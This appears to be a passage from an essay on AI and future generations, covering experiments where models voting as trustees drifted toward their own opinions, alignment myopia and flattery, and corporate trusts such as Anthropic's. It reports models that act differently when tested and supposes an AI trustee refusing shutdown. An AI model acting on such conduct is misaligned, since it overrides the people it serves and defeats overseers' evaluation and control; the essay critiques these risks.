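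As delegates, the models simply predicted the person's vote. As trustees, they scored from 0 to 100 how well off the person would be if the proposal passed and if it failed. The researchers combined the scores in two ways:

- In the first method, the model gave a score for each of six five-year periods, 30 years in all. The researchers applied a constant discount factor to each later period and added up the results. For a long-term trustee, the factor was close to 1.
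- In the second, the model gave one score for the short term and one for the long term, and the researchers took a weighted average.

Whichever outcome had the higher total got the vote. One of the imaginary voters was Maria, a Republican who looks after her elderly parents. As her delegate, Claude voted against universal healthcare because of her politics. As her trustee, it gave her these scores:

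| | Short term | Long term |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Universal healthcare passes | 55 | 70 |
| It fails | 75 | 50 |

If the long term has a weight of *w*, passing the proposal is worth 55 + 15*w* and rejecting it is worth 75 − 25*w*. The two are equal when *w* is 0.5, so the trustee votes for the proposal if *w* is greater than 0.5.

The researchers had first asked each model for its own view of every policy, with no voter in mind. These default views were mostly liberal on contested policies. The next table shows how often the votes on those policies matched the default views.

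| Model | As delegate | As long-term trustee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

For example, the four models supported more immigration for 59% of the voters on average when acting as delegates, and for 92% when acting as long-term trustees.

On the policies with an expert consensus, the trustees usually moved towards the experts. For example, support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. But the models' default views on these policies almost always matched the experts' (the exception was a vote by Claude on genetically modified food). A trustee that ignored the voter and followed its own opinion would therefore also have done better. The study would provide stronger evidence of good judgment if it included policies on which the models and the experts disagreed.

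The trustees sometimes voted against their own opinions. Claude Sonnet opposed a higher minimum wage by default, but as trustee it voted for one on behalf of 72% of the voters. It presumably took the voters' incomes into account.

### Whose votes changed

Most of the change came from Republicans. This table shows how often the votes cast for each group matched the models' defaults on contested policies.

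| Group | As delegate | As long-term trustee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

The three political groups were 73 points apart when the models predicted their opinions but only 24 points apart when the models estimated their interests. People's long-term interests may be more alike than their politics, or the models may assume that everyone would benefit from the policies the models prefer. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because it included no real Republicans whose lives could be compared with the estimates.

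As a trustee, GPT-4o considered a longer time horizon and also based its vote on what would benefit the voter instead of what the voter believed. That second difference changed the vote of another imaginary voter, Margaret, a Republican in poor health who supported her daughter and grandchildren. As her delegate, GPT-4o voted against a government pension for everyone over 65. As her trustee, it scored the pension at 85 in the short term and 90 in the long term, against 50 and 40 without it, so it would have voted for the pension even if it had considered only the short term.

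Fulay and colleagues found that votes moved closer to the models' defaults as the long term got more weight. The published averages combine two methods whose printed formulas use the same symbol for the weight. A value of 1 means counting all six periods equally in the first method but counting only the short term in the second, so the averages are reliable only if the researchers matched up the weights correctly.

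The smaller models also had trouble with the task. As trustee, GPT-4o mini voted to allow genetically modified food for all 100 voters, but when the question was reversed, it voted to ban it for 97% of them. It may have tended to assume that any proposal would do some good. The immigration result is more reliable, because the four trustees also rejected cuts to immigration for 88% of voters on average, up from 70% as delegates.

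The best models now available are much more capable than these four and may estimate people's interests more accurately. Fulay and colleagues found that the larger model from each company generally changed its votes more, so more capable trustees may not vote any closer to what people say they want.

Thirty years is also a short horizon for a trustee of humanity. Twenty of the voters were 65 or older, so many of them would probably die before the last period, and the scores did not include anyone born after them. A trustee for the people of 2150 would have to guess their interests without biographies, so its own opinions could influence its guesses even more.

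### Alignment myopia

The way developers train a model can also make it short-sighted. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "alignment myopia" for training that concentrates on what people like at the moment and neglects how it affects them later. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is prone to this, because a person can judge in a minute whether an answer is pleasant and clear, but not whether a year of such answers will leave them better off.

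A man who describes an argument with his sister and asks an AI who was right may well prefer an answer that agrees with him to one that asks what she might have been thinking. Denton and colleagues, who work at Google, cite research in which flattering AI made people less likely to see their own part in a conflict and less willing to repair the relationship. They also describe a year-long study in which cancer specialists using AI became more productive early on but gradually lost expertise, a loss that someone rating each answer separately would have missed.

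This is a different kind of short-sightedness from a high discount rate. A model could always choose $100,000 in ten years over $20,000 in six months and still flatter the man, because it learned in training what pleases people.

Denton and colleagues only reviewed existing research. They don't claim that training is the only cause of these harms, and some of the evidence is favourable. For example, practising a difficult conversation with an AI can give people more confidence in the real one. But their general point is plausible because recommendation systems have had the same problem. Platforms first selected content that people would click on. Many later switched to longer-term measures, such as whether users kept coming back, but someone may keep coming back because they are addicted.

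It is hard to measure an AI's effect on people's long-term good directly, because researchers would have to follow users for months or years, separate the AI's influence from everything else in their lives, and finish before the model became obsolete. Denton and colleagues still want developers to use evidence from whole conversations and from days, months and years of use.

But as Carlsmith warned, rewarding a model for results over long periods could give it long-range goals of its own. Developers could reduce this risk by using the long studies to learn which kinds of answer help people, then training the model to give such answers one at a time.

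They would still have to decide what counts as a person's good. If they left this to a model, it might substitute its own opinions, as the trustees did. Denton and colleagues acknowledge the danger of paternalism and don't want a single fixed idea of well-being to replace people's immediate preferences. They ask developers to state whose welfare they are trying to improve, over what period and according to which values.

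### Opinions about future generations

None of these experiments has a model choose between people alive today and people born later. *Story Imprinting* (2026) comes closer, although its main subject is how models pick up traits from fictional characters. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one character defends a moral position to another. Some characters argue for safeguarding future generations and others for helping people alive today.

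The researchers also linked these characters to universities with details such as a Yale sweatshirt or a Wichita State cup. In one set of stories, characters from elite universities defended the future and the others defended the present. A second set reversed these roles, and a third assigned them at random. Afterwards the researchers asked each model open questions about moral priorities and had it choose between fictional charities. The table shows how often each model favoured the future.

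| Training | Open questions | Choice of charity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (original GPT-4.1) | 25% | 16% |
| Elite characters defend the present | 21% | 45% |
| Universities assigned at random | 28% | 69% |
| Elite characters defend the future | 55% | 72% |

The models moved towards the views of the elite characters. Earlier experiments in the same paper suggest that a model adopts traits more readily from characters who resemble its usual persona, and the researchers think GPT-4.1's persona resembles people from elite universities. A simpler explanation is that the model treats prestigious sources as more reliable, though the researchers cite other work that counts against this explanation.

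For charities, even training on stories in which elite characters defended the present nearly tripled the share of choices that favoured the future. The same training slightly reduced that share on the open questions. So whether this model counts as a longtermist depends on how someone asks, and training on a few thousand stories about sweatshirts and cups can change the answer. Developers who want a model to hold a particular view of future people cannot assume that it will learn a sensible one from its training data.

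A model's answers to questions also don't reliably predict what it will do. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) tested three newer open models, Gemma 4, Qwen 3.8 and Muse Glimmer. It used 15 choice tasks, ten established and five designed for the study, to estimate how much weight each model gave to its own payoff, its partner's payoff, inequality and the environment. The models then played three games in which these considerations conflicted. In one game, two players harvest a shared resource that collapses if they take too much.

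The estimates from the choice tasks did not consistently predict how the models played, but behaviour in one game helped predict behaviour in the others. The experiment did not compare the models' answers about time with their behaviour, and no game lasted more than five rounds. Still, the results give some reason to doubt that a model that picks the future-focused charity would also avoid overfishing.

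Abels and colleagues also note that the same move can have several causes. A model that takes too much in the second round may give little weight to later rounds, or it may have failed to predict that the resource would collapse. They estimate both together, because someone who looked only at the catch could mistake poor planning for impatience.

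## Who may decide on behalf of future people

When a model votes as someone's trustee, as in the experiment by Fulay and colleagues, that person can say the vote was wrong. People who will be born in 2150 can't vote, object or consent, and Häggström's proposal to ask a majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence would leave them out too. Anyone who aligns an AI with their interests has to rely on somebody's judgement of what those interests are, so it matters who makes that judgement and who can overrule it.

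### Burke's trustee

In November 1774 Bristol elected two members of Parliament who disagreed about what they owed their voters. Henry Cruger, a political radical, favoured binding instructions from voters. Burke replied in *Speech to the Electors of Bristol* that a member should give voters' wishes great weight and always put their interests before his own, but that he betrays them if he gives up his judgement to please them.

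Burke argued that making laws is a matter of reason, so it makes little sense to decide before discussing, or for those who decide to be three hundred miles from those who hear the arguments. He also held that Parliament was the assembly of one nation with one interest, so Bristol's member should not support something the city wanted if it would clearly hurt the rest of the country.

The case for delegates is that people usually know their own lives better than a representative does, and that a representative free to ignore them may mistake his own opinions for their interests. Burke conceded that if government were a matter of will, the voters' will should come first. Much of politics, such as how much tax to pay for a park, surely is a matter of will.

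Nobody can act as a delegate for people who don't exist yet, because they can't give instructions. Burke's argument that decisions should be made by those who hear the debate applies easily to future people, since they can't hear it and someone who can has to decide for them. His idea of a single common interest is less helpful. People in 2100 might want to burn the last natural gas, which people in 2300 would need to make fertiliser, and a trustee for "future people" would have to choose between them.

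Burke's voters could also dismiss him, which future people can't do to their trustee. He acted against their wishes on trade with Ireland and other matters, and by 1780 he was clearly going to lose, so he withdrew. The voters' power was limited, though, because his patron, Lord Rockingham, then gave him a safe seat, and he stayed in Parliament, helping to make the laws that governed Bristol, until 1794.

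The political theorist Hanna Pitkin argued in *The Concept of Representation* (1967) that people can be represented, rather than merely taken care of, only if they can act and judge for themselves. On her account, a trustee for the people of 2150 is more like an infant's guardian than a member of Parliament. But the comparison is imperfect, because a guardian usually answers to a court, and the infant may grow up and complain while the guardian is still alive.

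Some proposals avoid guardians by consulting only living people. Konya and colleagues suggest that a system affecting only some people, such as a local government, should follow the will of those people. This works well for a bus route, but nearly everyone a ten-thousand-year nuclear waste store could affect will be born too late to be consulted on its design.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* recommends consulting all living humans because people who disagree about much else could accept this, not because it is ideal. It also warns against treating superintelligence as a prize, because that encourages people to race for it. A group that claimed to speak for trillions of unborn people could make the race worse, because rivals would expect their own wishes to count for almost nothing if that group won.

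### Public bodies for future generations

Some governments have appointed guardians for future generations. The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 requires Welsh ministers, councils, health boards and other public bodies to set long-term objectives and take all reasonable steps to meet them. They must meet present needs without making it harder for later generations to meet their own. A Future Generations Commissioner advises these bodies, reviews their work and makes recommendations, but cannot cancel a project. A public body must publish its response to a recommendation, and can decline it if it has a good reason or prefers another way of reaching the same objective.

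The duty is legally binding but hard to enforce. In a legal challenge to a school closure in Neath Port Talbot, a High Court judge considered the Act too general and aspirational to enforce by judicial review.

The best-known decision under Wales's Well-being of Future Generations Act concerned a proposed motorway around Newport. The first future generations commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed it, and in 2019 the first minister, Mark Drakeford, dropped it, although a planning inspector had recommended building it. Drakeford cited the cost and the effect on the environment, so he might have made the same choice without the Act. It is hard to tell how much difference the Act has made, because we can't observe what would have happened in Wales without it, and most of the people it is supposed to help are not yet alive.

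The United Nations and the European Commission have less power over governments. In September 2024 UN member states adopted a Declaration on Future Generations, which commits them to take future people into account and to review progress in 2028. It is a political promise that no court can enforce. The European Commission has had a commissioner for intergenerational fairness since December 2024, and in 2025 it consulted a panel of about 150 citizens to help it prepare a strategy. Such a strategy describes what the Commission intends to do and binds member states only if EU legislators turn it into law.

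Germany's constitution makes the state responsible for protecting the natural foundations of life for future generations. In 2021 the Federal Constitutional Court ordered parliament to set out how greenhouse gas emissions would fall after 2030, because the existing law left too much of the reduction until then. But the plaintiffs won because drastic cuts later would restrict their own freedom. The court held that people not yet born have no fundamental rights at present. Future generations still benefited because some young Germans had a similar interest and could sue.

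Parliaments can also abolish or weaken the guardians they create. Israel's parliament set up a commission for future generations in 2001 and let it lapse after its first commissioner's term. Hungary created a separate ombudsman for future generations in 2008 and reduced the post to that of a deputy ombudsman in 2012.

### Companies that promise long-term benefit

AI companies have also made promises. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before the company sold shares to the public, says the company's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". This phrase could cover everyone who will ever live, or only the later lives of people alive now.

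Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance its public benefit purpose against the financial interests of its stockholders and the interests of people its conduct affects. The law professor Stavros Gadinis notes in *Berkeley Law professor* (2026) that a Delaware court confirmed this duty in July 2026, while holding that directors of ordinary companies must focus solely on stockholders' wealth. The duty leaves open how much each interest should count. Experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic has wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society (ABC News, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026).

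Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to help the company keep this balance. The next table combines the voting rights in the filing with the board seat numbers from *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

| Group | Formal power |
| --- | --- |
| The trust, designed for five trustees | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
| The seven co-founders | Cast 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the election of the other three directors |
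| Other employees | Vote on certain limited matters |
| Other voting stockholders | Share the remaining 49.9% of general votes |

According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, so they act mainly by choosing directors. If they thought a new model endangered later generations, they could appoint directors who would refuse to release it.

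The trust's majority of board seats is useful only if those seats are filled. In early October, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reported that one of the trust's four seats had been empty since May. That left three directors from the trust and three others, and the chief executive could normally break a tie. The trust was also entitled to advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, so that it would have time to intervene.

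The founders have other ways to prevail. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that they and the employees can together overrule the trust, and that the trust will run Anthropic only once enough founders have left. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that once most of the founders have gone and their special share no longer exists, Anthropic's directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which makes it harder for outsiders to replace the board quickly. This arrangement protects the company's long-term purpose from a hostile buyer, but it would also protect a board that misunderstood that purpose.

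### Who could enforce these purposes

When a trust holds money for a child, the child can usually sue a trustee who misuses it. Anthropic's trust has no beneficiaries in this sense. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by the lawyers who designed the trust, explained that it exists for a purpose, and that the company and sufficiently large, long-standing groups of stockholders can enforce it. A supermajority of stockholders could also change the trust without the trustees' consent, though the required majority would grow over time. Morley and colleagues called this a failsafe, while a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, pointed to the same rule as a possible weakness.

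These were the terms in 2023, and outsiders have had trouble following them since. Just before the 2026 filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translation of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reported that the trust's rules were still undisclosed.

Delaware law lets stockholders sue directors who fail to balance the interests as required. In a listed company, holding $2 million in shares is enough. That is a little over a millionth of Anthropic at the $1.5 trillion valuation Reuters expected, so many investors would qualify. But directors owe no legal duty to the people who are supposed to benefit. Someone born in 2150 would have to buy shares before suing over what directors did in 2026, which would be much too late to help.

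OpenAI's 2018 charter said the company's primary fiduciary duty was to humanity. A fiduciary duty is normally one that somebody can enforce in court, which humanity as a whole cannot do. Since October 2025 the non-profit OpenAI Foundation has controlled the business. Stokel-Walker reports that the foundation owns 26% of the company and can appoint and remove all its directors. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds.

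OpenAI set out these powers in an agreement with California's attorney general, so a public official has some ability to hold the company to them. This seems to me an advantage over relying on stockholders, who may lose money if the company puts future people first. However, the attorney general answers to living Californians, and many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. The chair of the safety committee, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board.

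Legal powers may not be enough. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees revolted and investors applied pressure, and four days later he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. An independent review found that the board had acted because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about AI safety. But directors who opposed a release because they thought it was dangerous for people in 2150 would face the same employees and investors, and the people they were trying to protect could not apply any pressure in their support.

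Trustees also have to know what is happening inside the company, and Gadinis considers this the weakest part of Anthropic's arrangements. In corporate scandals from Equity Funding to FTX, insiders knew about the problems well before outsiders. Anthropic warns that its models have behaved differently when they detected a test, and that it doesn't monitor all the ways people use them. Gadinis credits the company for holding back its most capable model until it had satisfactory safeguards, although it lost considerable revenue by doing so. This is better evidence of its priorities than a statement of purpose, though avoiding a near-term disaster would also protect the company's customers and reputation.

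### How much living people already care

If living people cared about future people as much as about themselves, an AI that served the living would need no separate trustee for the future. Survey estimates of how close people come to this level of concern vary widely.

Maureen Cropper, Sema Aydede and Paul Portney surveyed about 3,000 American households for *Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (1994). They asked people to choose between two government programmes, for example one that would save 100 lives now and one that would save 200 lives in 50 years. The median respondent treated saving six people in 25 years, or 45 people in 100 years, as equal to saving one person today.

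Suppose a leaking waste dump will kill 1,000 people, and the money needed to repair it could save 100 people today instead. If the deaths are 25 years away, an AI that used the median answers would count them as 167 present deaths and repair the dump. If they are a century away, it would count them as 22 and leave the dump alone.

But many people who preferred to save lives now expected that society would find another way to save the later ones, which reflects optimism about technology rather than indifference to future people. In *Measuring Intergenerational Time Preference* (2003), Shane Frederick asked the question more directly by having people compare one death from pollution next year with one in 100 years. Most said the two were equally bad.

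So an AI that serves living people would give people a century from now somewhere between about 2% and all of the concern that an impartial person would, depending on the survey question. The low figure is probably closer to how people choose when money is short, and the high figure to what they believe about the value of a life. An AI could therefore neglect the future badly if it followed people's choices, but might neglect it very little if it followed their considered beliefs. Neither survey asked about people living more than a century from now.

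Schubert and colleagues' research on human extinction, mentioned earlier, also found that wording mattered. They asked 2,507 people from the British and American public and British students to compare peace with a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity and one that kills everyone. Most thought extinction should be prevented, but they saw a bigger difference between peace and the first catastrophe than between the first and the second. More people found extinction uniquely bad when prompted to consider the long-term consequences. This gives some support to the hope that reflection would make people care more about the future, although a survey prompt involves very little reflection.

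### Accountability and neglect

Critics of bodies that act for the far future complain that these bodies are accountable to nobody. A trustee for 10¹⁴ future people can always say that they outnumber the living people who object. The future people cannot contradict him, and any mistake will probably come to light only after his death. Trustees may also choose their own successors, as Anthropic's do. The law professor Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people for such consequential decisions is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

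Defenders can reply that ordinary politics gives future people no protection from the living. A council that faces an election in two years has a reason to cancel repairs to its sea wall, and the people who will live behind the wall in 2100 can't vote the council out. If a town refuses to appoint a trustee, the council still decides for future residents, and it may never discuss what they would want.

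Both sides have a good point, and how much each point matters depends on what the trustee can do. A trustee who can demand forecasts, publish objections and force a second vote can help future people without knowing much about them. For example, a trustee might be able to make parliament vote twice, with an election in between, before it passes a law that later parliaments could not repeal. The trustee would only need to assume that people in 2150 will want to be able to change the law, whatever else they value. If the trustee could instead move money from hospitals to space settlement, future people's supposed wishes would matter much more, and so would the trustee's mistakes.

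The power to halt a dangerous AI release falls between these two cases. A company can usually release a model later, but it may be unable to undo a release that goes badly. Delay can also lead to deaths, as Bostrom showed with his timing model, so living people need a way to end a halt that has gone on too long. It would be better to give this power to voters or their representatives than to stockholders, who earn more if the company releases the model. The procedure should take long enough that a government cannot abolish the trustee simply because its advice is inconvenient at the time.

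An AI would make a riskier trustee than Burke. If it acted on its own view of what the people of 2150 need and refused to let anyone switch it off, neither the living nor the people of 2150 could dismiss it. It can do much of the useful work without that power by publishing its flood forecasts for voters to read before the election.
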